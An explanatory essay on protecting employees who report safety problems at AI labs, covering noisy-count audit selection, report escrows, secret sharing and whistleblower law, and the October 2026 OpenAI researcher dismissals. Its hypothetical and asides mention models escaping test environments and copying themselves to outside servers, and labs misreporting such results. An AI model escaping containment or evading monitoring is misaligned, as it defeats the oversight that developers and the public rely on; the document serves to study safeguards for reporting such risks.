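*Randomised response* is a survey technique that Warner proposed in 1965 to get honest answers to embarrassing questions. Some answers are random, so a "yes" doesn't prove that it is true of the person who gave it. In the auditing version, with probability p the auditor ignores the reports and picks a company at random. Otherwise it picks the company with the most reports.

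Richter and Kusner prove that an auditor who protects reporters by sometimes choosing companies at random can hardly do better than pure chance. With five companies, one report raises the lab's chance of being audited first from 1/5 to (1 − p) + p/5, where p is the probability that the auditor ignores the reports and chooses at random. This increase, 0.8(1 − p), must not exceed the privacy limit δ. For δ = 0.1, p must be at least 0.875. The auditor then picks the wrong company at least 70% of the time, compared with 80% if it always chose at random.

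In the same example, with p = 0.875, the lab has a 30% chance of being audited if there is a report and a 20% chance if there isn't. If the lab initially thinks a report is 50% likely, an audit raises that to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 60%, and no audit lowers it to about 47%. If the lab guesses that there was a report when it is audited and that there wasn't when it isn't, it is right 55% of the time, which is exactly the limit.

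The 87.5% is only the minimum. For an unlimited series of audits, Richter and Kusner can guarantee δ = 0.1 only if the auditor ignores the reports in 98% of its choices, which leaves the error at 0.78. Worse, the error stays the same however strong the evidence is, because the auditor looks only at which company has the most reports. Fifty reports about one lab and none about the others would help no more than a single report.

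### Adding noise to the counts

Richter and Kusner's own method keeps the reports but blurs the counts:

1. The auditor keeps a separate count for each company of the reports received since its last audit.
2. At each step, it adds the new reports and some random noise to each count.
3. It audits the company with the highest noisy count.
4. It sets that company's count back to zero and starts it again with fresh noise.

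Each report is added to only one count, so only the noise in that count has to hide it. The auditor uses only the noisy counts to choose which companies to audit, so the lab can't learn more from the list of audits than from the noisy counts.

A report can stay in a count for many steps and influence the choice made at each one. If the auditor drew new noise at every step, an observer could average much of it out over 100 steps, so the noise would have to be large, with a standard deviation of about 40 reports for δ = 0.1.

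Richter and Kusner use a known technique that reuses old noise. After ℓ steps, the noise in a count is

z_ℓ + ½ z_{ℓ−1} + ⅜ z_{ℓ−2} + …,

where each z is a fresh random number. The weights follow the rule f₀ = 1, f_k = (1 − 1/(2k)) f_{k−1}. Let M² be the sum of the squared weights over all T steps of the scheme. Each z then needs a standard deviation of

σ = M / (2Φ⁻¹((1 + δ)/2)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. M² grows only as fast as log T, so σ grows as √log T. For δ = 0.1, σ is 6.3 for 100 steps and 7.2 for 1,000. The noise that accumulates in a count grows a little faster, in proportion to log T. For a company that has gone the whole period without an audit, it reaches about 10 reports after 100 steps and 13 after 1,000.

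Unlike randomised response, this method improves as the evidence mounts. The researchers simulated single choices among 5, 20, 50 and 200 companies, with leads of up to 128 reports and 1,000 trials for each setting. Mistakes became rarer as the lead grew, while the results for randomised response hardly changed. For five companies, 100 steps and δ = 0.1, their formulas give these probabilities when no other company has any reports:

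| Lead of the most-reported company | Chance that the auditor picks it |
|---|---|
| 1 report | 22% |
| 2 reports | 25% |
| 8 reports | 43% |
| 16 reports | 68% |
| 32 reports | 96% |

Choosing at random would pick the right company 20% of the time. Randomised response does about the same as the researchers set it up, but they made it ignore the reports in 99.9% of choices. Their proof shows that 98% is enough, and at that level it would pick the right company 22% of the time. So with a lead of one report, the new method does no better than the old one.

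A second simulation followed 50 companies over 1,000 steps, again with δ = 0.1. One company received an average of one report per step and the others 0.2 each. Over 100 runs, an auditor using the noisy counts chose companies with nearly as many pending reports as the most-reported one, while an auditor using randomised response did much worse. But each run involved about 10,800 reports, and Richter and Kusner had no data from real audits.

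### Few labs and few reports

Richter and Kusner suggest that a public authority, an AI-safety institute or a trusted outside evaluator could run their scheme for the most advanced AI developers. But there are only a few such companies, and probably few reports. The nonprofit Psst, which serves the whole tech industry as well as government staff, received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, according to GIJN. If a regulator received ten reports a year about five labs, the typical lead would be one or two reports, far smaller than the noise. Planning for fewer audits would barely help, because even with 20 quarterly choices over five years, the noise would reach about 8 reports.

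This problem follows from the definition, so better mathematics can't remove it. At δ = 0.1, a single report can raise the chance of any event by at most 10 percentage points, whether the event is an audit tomorrow or one within the next year. The regulator would need at least seven reports to raise a lab's chance of an audit from 20% to 90%. The lab can't infer much from an audit because one report has so little effect on whether it happens.

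That is a serious drawback for urgent risks. If an employee reports that a model is copying itself to outside servers, the regulator shouldn't leave its response to a lottery. It could count an urgent report as seven ordinary ones, but the lab could then learn as much from the audit as it could from seven reports. It would be more honest to announce an exception for emergencies, so that reporters know the regulator might act at once and the lab might guess why. If the regulator had an anonymous inbox, it could first ask reporters whether they accept that risk.

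The guarantee also covers only the choice of which lab is inspected. Suppose the noisy counts lead inspectors to the evaluator's lab, and they then ask for the 50-run test. The lab may doubt that a report caused the visit, but it will be sure that one prompted the request. Richter and Kusner acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't protect against narrow audits or leaked access logs.

An audit target can be smaller than a company, such as a team, a product line or a safety process. With ten safety processes at each of five labs, the auditor would choose among 50 targets, such as "pre-release testing at this lab". The guarantee would then cover the subject of the audit as well as the company. But the same few reports would be spread across ten times as many counts, so it would be even less likely that one target had a clear lead.

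### Inspecting every lab

If an auditor ignores reports when choosing which companies to inspect, its choices reveal nothing about the reports, so δ is zero. It could choose at random or follow a timetable, which is faster on average. If a regulator inspects one of five labs each month, the average wait between a report and an inspection is about two and a half months when it takes the labs in turn, and five months when it chooses at random.

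In an industry with thousands of companies, inspecting all of them often enough would usually cost too much, so auditors want reports to help them choose which to inspect. With five labs, a regulator could visit every one each quarter and would not have to choose. Richter and Kusner's method is more useful where there are many targets and many reports, which is not currently the case in advanced AI.

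Routine inspections could also keep an inspector's questions from revealing a source. Suppose every lab had to hand over the full results of its pre-release tests each quarter, with the date and model version of each. An inspector who had read the evaluator's report could open the 50-run file first, in the regulator's office, where the lab couldn't see which files he read. His later questions about the four escapes could plausibly have come from the files alone. He should also ask about some results that nobody reported, or the lab would learn that his questions always come from a source.

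Under such a regime, the regulator would need legal power to collect the records, secure systems to store them, and staff who could understand them. The companies now largely decide how much access outsiders get, as OpenAI did when METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in. A quarterly cycle is also too slow for an emergency.

The lab might also leave the file out. The inspector would know from the report that the file existed, but asking for it by name would show that someone had told him. He could instead ask all five labs to list every test in which a model left its test environment. If the lab answered "none", it would have made a false statement to a regulator, which could be more serious than an error in its published report. The lab with something to hide would still be the most suspicious of the question, especially if it arrived soon after the report.

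### The economic case for blurring reports

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, had already reached a similar conclusion by studying threats instead of guesses. In their model, a principal (such as a regulator) wants to intervene against an agent (such as a manager) who misbehaves. The principal relies on reports from a monitor (such as an employee) who can see the misbehaviour. The manager can threaten to retaliate against the employee if the regulator intervenes.

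If the regulator intervenes only after a report, the manager can keep the employee silent with a threat of retaliation and never have to carry it out, because no inspectors come. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a regulator that responds too readily to reports will stop receiving them. It has to weaken the link between reports and interventions by sometimes intervening without a report and sometimes not intervening after one.

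Making inspections partly random helps because it makes the manager's threat to punish the evaluator harder to sustain. Suppose the regulator inspects the lab 30% of the time after a report and 20% of the time without one. If the manager punishes the evaluator after every inspection, reporting raises her risk of punishment by 10 percentage points, instead of the 100 it would if inspections always followed reports and never happened otherwise. But reporting also raises the chance of an inspection by only 10 points, so she has no more reason to speak up than before. The manager, however, now has to punish her in one period out of five even if she keeps quiet, or the threat stops being credible. At an AI lab, that could mean losing a loyal engineer who is hard to replace, and a manager who won't accept that loss has to drop the threat.

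Chassang and Padró i Miquel also consider how a regulator can judge its own policy when it can't verify the reports. The policy affects who dares to report, so a fall in reports might mean either that there is less misconduct or that more people are afraid.

Blurring has been tested in at least one real workplace. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed workers at a large Bangladeshi garment manufacturer by phone. They used "hard garbling", in which the survey automatically records a random subset of people as having complained, so a recorded complaint doesn't prove that the worker made one. The researchers randomly assigned 2,245 workers to nine groups, each with a different combination of survey techniques, according to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*.

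| Complaint | Reported in the ordinary survey | Increase with garbling | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% | about 5.9% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% | about 6.7% |
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 45% | about 14.4% |

These large increases suggest that fear had kept many workers quiet. In principle, garbling could also encourage false complaints, because nobody is held accountable for making one.

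An investigator can still work out how common a problem is. If the survey marks 20% of people as complaining whatever they answer, and 25% of all records show a complaint, the share who really complained is (0.25 − 0.20)/0.80, or about 6%. A regulator could survey a lab's staff this way about something widespread, such as whether managers discourage them from writing down failed tests. But it wouldn't learn about the 50-run test, because too few people knew about it. If eight of the lab's 3,000 staff knew and all eight complained, they would add about six complaints to the 600 or so that the survey generates at random, and that random number varies by about 22.

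### Waiting for a second report

All these methods work better with more reports, but several people may know about a problem and each wait for someone else to report it first. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic propose an intermediary that holds a report and forwards it only under conditions agreed in advance. In their example, a victim of sexual harassment deposits a complaint that goes to the authorities only if at least one other person makes an allegation. Until then, nobody acts on it, so the employer has nothing to observe.

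Psst offers this kind of escrow to people in tech companies and government, and mentions AI specifically. It launched its online "safe" in January 2025. According to TIME, users pick their industry, employer and subject of concern from menus, and can either talk to a lawyer immediately or ask Psst to do nothing until someone else reports a similar concern. Psst's lawyers look for matches by hand. If they find one and both people agree, the lawyers put them in touch to discuss what to do, which may include a lawsuit.

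The service is still small. Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* reported in August 2025 that Psst had five employees and a network of outside lawyers. According to GIJN, 55 people deposited information in a test version of the safe during the first year, and Psst found at least one match. Few matches are likely among so few people spread over so many employers.

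The chance of a match depends mostly on how many people know about the problem. Suppose each colleague who knows has a 5% chance of depositing a report. If 60 people know, the first to deposit has a 95% chance of a match (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). That chance falls to 30% if eight people know and 5% if two know.

A match also depends on how people describe their concern. One employee might file the 50-run test under "misleading safety report" and another under "containment failure", and menu-based matching could miss the connection. Broader categories would catch it, but would also pair people with unrelated concerns.

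Psst's users have to trust its lawyers. The safe encrypts deposits, but TIME notes that a lawyer holds the key and that an adversary could sue Psst to get it. Legal privilege protects the contents only against people who respect the law. Psst's co-founder Jennifer Gibson has sketched a version in which a secure language model would match reports, so no human would read a report before there was a match.

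Trapp's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes a cryptographic alternative that the Harvard group ASML built with Psst. The reporter's device encrypts the report so that only the chosen recipient can read it, then splits the result into fragments and sends them to servers run by different organisations. When enough reports about the same company and subject have arrived, each server releases its fragments, and the recipient can reassemble and decrypt the reports.

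The splitting builds on an old idea called secret sharing. You can split the number 7 among three servers by choosing a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 4x, and giving each server one point on it: (1, 11), (2, 15) or (3, 19). Any two servers can draw the line and recover the 7, but a single server can't, because lines through its point can cross the axis anywhere. One dishonest server therefore can't open a report early, and one that refuses to cooperate can't stop the others from opening it. Even if the servers conspired, they would only get the encrypted report. Trapp says a prototype is available, along with a paper on how Psst could use it.

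Encryption doesn't protect escrow against a planted report. A lab that suspects someone has deposited a report could ask a loyal employee to deposit a matching one. The employee would pass any employment check because he works there, and if Psst introduced the two reporters, he would learn who the first one was. The lawyers can reduce this risk by questioning each person separately before any introduction.

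A second report doesn't make either person harder to find. If 60 people opened the file and two of them reported it, each of the 60 has a 1 in 30 chance of being a reporter instead of 1 in 60. But two independent accounts are more believable than one, and dismissing one reporter doesn't silence the other. Gibson told TIME that people who come forward as a group tend to fare better. In her example, a group of former Microsoft employees revealed that the company was pitching its AI to oil companies. Microsoft couldn't immediately tell who had provided the information, so it couldn't go after one person.

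### When only one person knows

Suppose the evaluator ran the 50-run test alone and nobody else has opened the file. An escrow that waits for a second report will never release hers. She could ask for it to go to a lawyer after, say, 60 days without a match, but it would still be a single report that points to her.

Richter and Kusner's method would still hide whether she had reported, but her report would do little to bring about an audit. If inspectors came anyway, they could not mention the test without exposing her.

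An evaluator who reports a test result might be safer if more of her colleagues had access to it. If a lab let all its evaluators read each other's results by default, 40 people could have made the report instead of one. Security staff would probably object, and she could hardly propose the change herself just before reporting without drawing suspicion.

That leaves routine inspections, which would protect her as long as the lab handed over the file with the rest. If the lab withheld it, any request specific enough to obtain it would identify her.

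## What protects a reporter once the employer knows the name?

Once an AI company knows who reported it, the reporter's main protection is the law, which may let her sue for money or to get her job back. Dissidents such as Ali Al-Shofa, whom a Bahraini court sent to prison over tweets, had no comparable protection. A Californian court can order a lab to take an employee back, but American law mostly covers reports of illegal conduct made to the government or inside the company. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that seems to be about their contacts with outside safety groups, and no law clearly protected them.

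### How a retaliation claim works

Most American employees work at will, but whistleblower laws forbid employers from firing them for certain reasons. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes these laws as a patchwork. No federal statute protects all private-sector whistleblowers, although some protect particular groups, such as railway and food-processing workers. States have their own statutes. Courts also typically stop employers from firing people for reasons that violate a clearly established public policy, but even a lawyer may struggle to predict whether that rule applies to a new case.

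An employee who sues for retaliation usually has to prove four things:

1. She made a report that the law protects.
2. The employer knew about the report, or at least suspected her of making it.
3. The employer then harmed her, for example by dismissing her.
4. The report was a reason for the harm.

California makes the last of these fairly easy. The employee has to show only that the report was probably a contributing factor. The employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway, for legitimate reasons. If a lab claims that it dismissed the evaluator for copying files, it has to show that it would also have dismissed someone who copied the same files and reported nothing.

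Anyone who reported anonymously has a harder time proving what the employer knew. Suppose the evaluator uses Tor to tell California's attorney general about the 50-run test, and nobody at the lab connects her with the report. A month later the lab cuts two of its 40 evaluators to save money, and she is one of them. She had a 5% chance of being cut if the lab chose at random, and a manager who didn't know she had made the report can't have punished her for it. Her lawyer may have a dated copy that proves she wrote it, but the copy doesn't show what managers knew when they chose her.

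Successful anonymity can therefore weaken a later retaliation claim. A reporter whose anonymity fails may be better placed, because California's main whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, also forbids employers from retaliating against an employee they believe has reported something or may do so. The lab's own search for the source could supply evidence of that belief. If security staff used a chatbot to look for the source and it produced her name, her lawyer could demand the record of that search during the lawsuit.

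If the reporter thinks the lab is about to identify her, she can also have her lawyer write to tell it that she has made a protected report. The lab then can't plausibly claim it didn't know about the report if it dismisses her the following week.

### California and SB 53

LawAI considers section 1102.5 the most important existing protection for staff at the leading AI companies, most of which have their headquarters in California. It covers employees who reasonably believe that someone has broken a federal, state or local law and report it to a government agency or to someone in the company with the authority to deal with it. It doesn't cover reports of dangers that don't involve breaking a law.

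California's AI safety law, SB 53, partly fills that gap. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An employee whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents can report either of two things, if she has reasonable cause to believe them:

- The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a *catastrophic risk*.
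- The company has violated SB 53's own rules on transparency and safety.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

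The evaluator's job probably qualifies her. Escaping control is on the list, but 4 breakouts from a test environment may not meet the threshold, so she might do better to report a violation of SB 53. The law forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and the lab said in its published safety report that the model never broke out. The law would still protect her if the test turned out to have used an early version of the model, as long as her belief was reasonable when she reported it. The lab could reply that the test was too minor to have any bearing on catastrophic risk.

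SB 53 leaves out many people who might see the same file. It doesn't cover an engineer who maintains the lab's servers and has no responsibility for safety risks. It doesn't cover contractors either, although LawAI describes an earlier draft that did. Staff who work in London or Dublin probably can't rely on a California employment law. To be protected, covered employees also have to report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate, and not to journalists or outside safety groups.

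Nolan reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI around the start of October 2026, as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks from the company's models. His office therefore already has a reason to listen to an OpenAI employee who knows about such an incident. She has much better legal protection if she tells his office than if she tells a researcher at a nonprofit.

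Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports. The company must update the reporter monthly on its investigation and share reports at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except that a report accusing an officer or director need not go to that person. The evaluator could use the channel to ask about the 50-run test without giving her name, though the company might still identify her from the file's access log.

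An employee who wins a case under SB 53 can recover her legal fees. She can also ask a court to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and the company can't suspend that order by appealing. An early order could help her more than damages, because a safety researcher who spends three years outside a lab loses touch with the models she used to study.

### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects many more kinds of people, including employees, contractors, subcontractors' staff, shareholders, board members, trainees, former staff and job applicants. They can report inside the organisation or go straight to a public authority. Since 2 August 2026 the directive has also applied to breaches of the AI Act. Each member state implements it through its own laws, so the details vary, including whether authorities must accept anonymous reports.

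Under European law, an employee in Dublin would have to show that she reported a breach and then suffered harm. The court would presume that the harm was retaliation, and the lab would have to prove that it had acted on other, justified grounds. If the lab hadn't known about her report, it would have to prove that, whereas in California she would have to prove that it had known. Anyone who reports anonymously and is later identified keeps the same protection.

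The directive covers both unlawful conduct and conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules, so it can cover some dangerous behaviour that is arguably legal, provided the EU has a rule on the subject. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce systemic risks. A lab that ran a containment test and ignored a result it disliked might be defeating the purpose of that rule, even if it had technically carried out an evaluation.

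A reporter can also go public and keep her protection in some cases, mainly when the authorities have failed to act within the time allowed (usually three months) or when she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. American whistleblower laws rarely give private employees similar protection.

Staff outside Europe get much less protection from this. The evaluator could send a report from California through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, but that wouldn't bring her job under Irish or French employment law. California law might not protect her either, since section 1102.5 covers violations of American law and SB 53 doesn't list European authorities as recipients. She would be safer if she also reported the matter to California's attorney general.

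The directive doesn't apply in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. A 1998 British law protects workers who report something they reasonably believe is likely to endanger someone's health or safety, even if no one has broken the law.

### The bill in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would give the US a single national rule. It has support from both parties, including a Democrat and a Republican who introduced a matching bill in the House. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the bill's most important feature is that it covers danger as well as lawbreaking. It would protect employees who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect those who report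 security flaws that might let someone steal a model's weights.

Bullock and Arnold illustrate the gap in existing law with a hypothetical lab whose tests show that people can talk its new model into carrying out cyberattacks that would do tens of millions of dollars in damage. The lab adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get round, misrepresents the test results in public, and dismisses an employee who tells the government. Bullock and Arnold doubted in 2025 that she would have any legal recourse. SB 53 probably would not protect her either, because the damage is far below its $1 billion threshold, unless the attacks could also injure more than 50 people. The federal bill would protect her.

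The bill's wording has precedents in existing law. Federal employees have similar protection, and LawAI notes that Illinois protects any employee in the state who reports a "substantial and specific danger" in good faith. Bullock and Arnold expect the word "specific" to exclude warnings about highly speculative future harms, which could seriously limit the protection for AI researchers, who often worry about what the next model might do.

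| Law | Whom it protects | Whom they can tell | Lawful but dangerous conduct | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in California | Government, or people in the company who can act | Not covered | In force |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees who work on safety risks | Attorney general, federal authorities, some people in the company | Covered if the risk is catastrophic | In force since January 2026 |
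| EU directive and AI Act | Employees, contractors, shareholders, applicants and others | The company or an authority; the public in some cases | Covered if it defeats the purpose of EU rules | Applied to the AI Act since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors, past and present | Government, or inside the company | Covered if the danger is substantial and specific | Bill |

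In mid-2025 Bullock and Arnold thought the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. Congress had not passed it by August 2026. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Agreements to stay silent

A company can discourage reports by having staff sign confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements. The best-known example is the OpenAI exit agreement that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. It barred anyone who signed from ever criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI apologised, promised not to enforce them and removed them from future contracts.

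OpenAI's retreat didn't change the law that let it propose such terms. LawAI explains that American courts generally let adults sign away their rights unless the contract violates an important public policy. A court might well refuse to enforce an agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but even an unenforceable agreement can silence an employee who can't afford to test it in court. The federal bill would address this by making its protections impossible to waive. SB 53 already forbids frontier developers to use contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports.

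Neither would let staff share confidential information with anyone they liked. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because its owner keeps it secret, and disclosing one wrongfully can lead to a lawsuit or prosecution. Since 2016 federal law has made an exception for people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The exception would let the evaluator show the attorney general the results of the 50-run test if she suspected the lab's safety report was illegal. It wouldn't cover her if she sent the results to a newspaper, or if she thought the lab's conduct was dangerous but legal.

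Company policies have improved since 2024, at least on paper. In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which includes an anonymous hotline and a promise not to retaliate. As of mid-2025, it was the only leading lab to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic promised in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, that staff could anonymously report breaches of that policy. It also promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed an EU code of practice that commits them not to retaliate against workers who inform the authorities about systemic risks.

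A policy that invites internal reports doesn't guarantee that managers will welcome them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, had written a memo warning that the company needed to protect its model weights and training secrets from foreign spies. He gave it to the board after a major security incident. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said that human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. OpenAI accused him of leaking. By his account, the leak was a planning document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment.

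### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni became public on 1 October 2026. All three had worked on keeping advanced models *monitorable*, meaning that people can follow a model's written reasoning well enough to notice if it plans something harmful. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni also worked on that investigation, and Wang had helped lead the programme that sets out OpenAI's case that its models are safe.

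The timing made the dismissals look worse. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. At the end of the month OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which AI companies committed to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. The dismissals came two days later, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by people who support AI whistleblowers.

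OpenAI first accused the three of mishandling sensitive information, then described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. On 9 October it wrote that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It called the matter a breach of trust but again didn't specify what the three had shared. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

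The researchers gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they never believed their dealings with outsiders went beyond their jobs' mandates. They deny leaking to The Information and say the leak damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for less monitorable models. They had also heard a rumour that somebody had shared a memo for the board, but nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them, so they had had no chance to answer it.

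| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and top executives knew about his work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |
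| Wang | Opening an executive's email | Her inbox mixed the executive's emails with her own, and she reported the mistake within minutes |

Korbak says he heard the reason in a meeting and never got it in writing. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building.

The two accounts don't completely contradict each other. An employee can have permission to talk to METR and still tell it more than the company's rules allow. If the rules were changing during the investigation, he might not have known where the limit was. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while Korbak and colleagues ask the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups so that nobody has to guess. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the rules that applied in September and describing how each of the three broke them, without revealing the information they shared.

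This dispute is about what Korbak was allowed to say. Tor could have concealed when he and METR were in touch, but that would not have resolved the disagreement. METR had to know who he was, and OpenAI had given him the job of talking to METR.

American law offers little help to the three if they lost their jobs over outside contacts. Bullock knew of no law covering such disclosures and withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly. The federal bill wouldn't have helped either, since it covers only reports to the government or inside the company. Balesni's discussions with board members and executives might be a better basis for a claim. He would have to show that he used them to report a violation of the law or a catastrophic risk, and that doing so contributed to his dismissal. If he could, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway,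 and "a breach of trust" would not be specific enough.

### Signal chats and a letter from Congress

A later report, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), suggests that secrecy was part of the dispute after all. OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three researchers after checking their personal phones and finding that they had switched on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, which had also investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The researchers maintain that they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

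If the report is right, OpenAI knew about some of their outside work but perhaps not about these conversations. Signal's encryption didn't help once the company had the phones. The disappearing messages may have counted against them, because the setting looks like an attempt to hide something, though many people use it as good security practice. Deleted messages also can't prove that a conversation was innocent. A Syrian activist whose phone the police seized was better off if his old messages were gone, but an employee who expects to defend herself in court may need hers.

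Few private employers can force someone to hand over a personal phone without a court order. But an at-will employee who refuses may lose her job, so any consent she gives may not be free.

On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. They also asked 11 sets of questions, including what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason for dismissal, and requested answers by 13 November.

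The letter also described an internal warning that seems to have achieved little. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees told executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the letter, which cited The New York Times, the executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. When OpenAI answered an earlier letter from Congress on 31 August, it didn't mention these warnings. If the employees had used the internal channel that SB 53 requires, OpenAI's directors should have seen their concern within three months, but the law wouldn't have obliged the directors to slow the tests.

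On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo, for example, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models, training data and monitoring records.

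The agreements make it clearer when staff may talk to outsiders, but they limit how outsiders can use what they hear. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Suppose the evaluator worked at OpenAI and told Apollo about the 50-run test. If Apollo couldn't find the results in the records it has access to and OpenAI wouldn't confirm them, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. The evaluator would also have little legal protection for the conversation, because Apollo is neither a government agency nor part of OpenAI.

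### Is it safer to sue or to stay hidden?

Legal remedies come late because a researcher can't start proving that her report contributed to her dismissal until she has lost her job, and the lab can afford to prolong the case. Winning may bring back her salary, but it can't make colleagues trust her or another lab hire her. American whistleblower programmes sometimes pay people for taking that risk, though SB 53 offers no reward. The SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to at least 444 whistleblowers since 2012, according to Bullock and Arnold, or about $5 million each on average.

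A rough calculation shows how anonymity can be worth more than a stronger legal claim. Suppose retaliation would cost the evaluator $1 million, and a lab that knows she reported it has a 60% chance of retaliating, close to the rate Beri and Baker found in well-known cases. If she reports openly, suppose she has a 40% chance of winning the money back in court. Her expected loss is then 0.6 × 0.6 × $1 million = $360,000. If she reports anonymously and the lab traces her, suppose her chance of winning falls to 20%, because she also has to prove the lab knew she was the reporter. With a 25% chance of being traced, her expected loss is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.8 × $1 million = $120,000.

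On these figures, anonymity is the better choice unless the reporter's chance of being traced is above 75%. Tracing is very unlikely when there are thousands of possible sources. But if she is the only person who ran the test, she is almost certain to be traced, and she would do better to give her name at the start and build the strongest legal case she can.

The calculation leaves out whether her report achieves anything. A named reporter can testify under oath, explain which version of the model the lab tested, and correct the company when it gives a misleading answer. The three OpenAI researchers could answer the accusations point by point because they had signed the letter. Three weeks later, members of Congress asked the company about each of them by name. An unsigned letter with the same content would have been much easier to ignore.

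A reporter can give her name to the attorney general and ask his office to keep it from the lab. His investigators could then question her, and she might testify later if the case needed it. If the lab identified her and dismissed her, the office's records would show that she had made a protected report first, but she would still have to prove that the lab knew about the report when it dismissed her.
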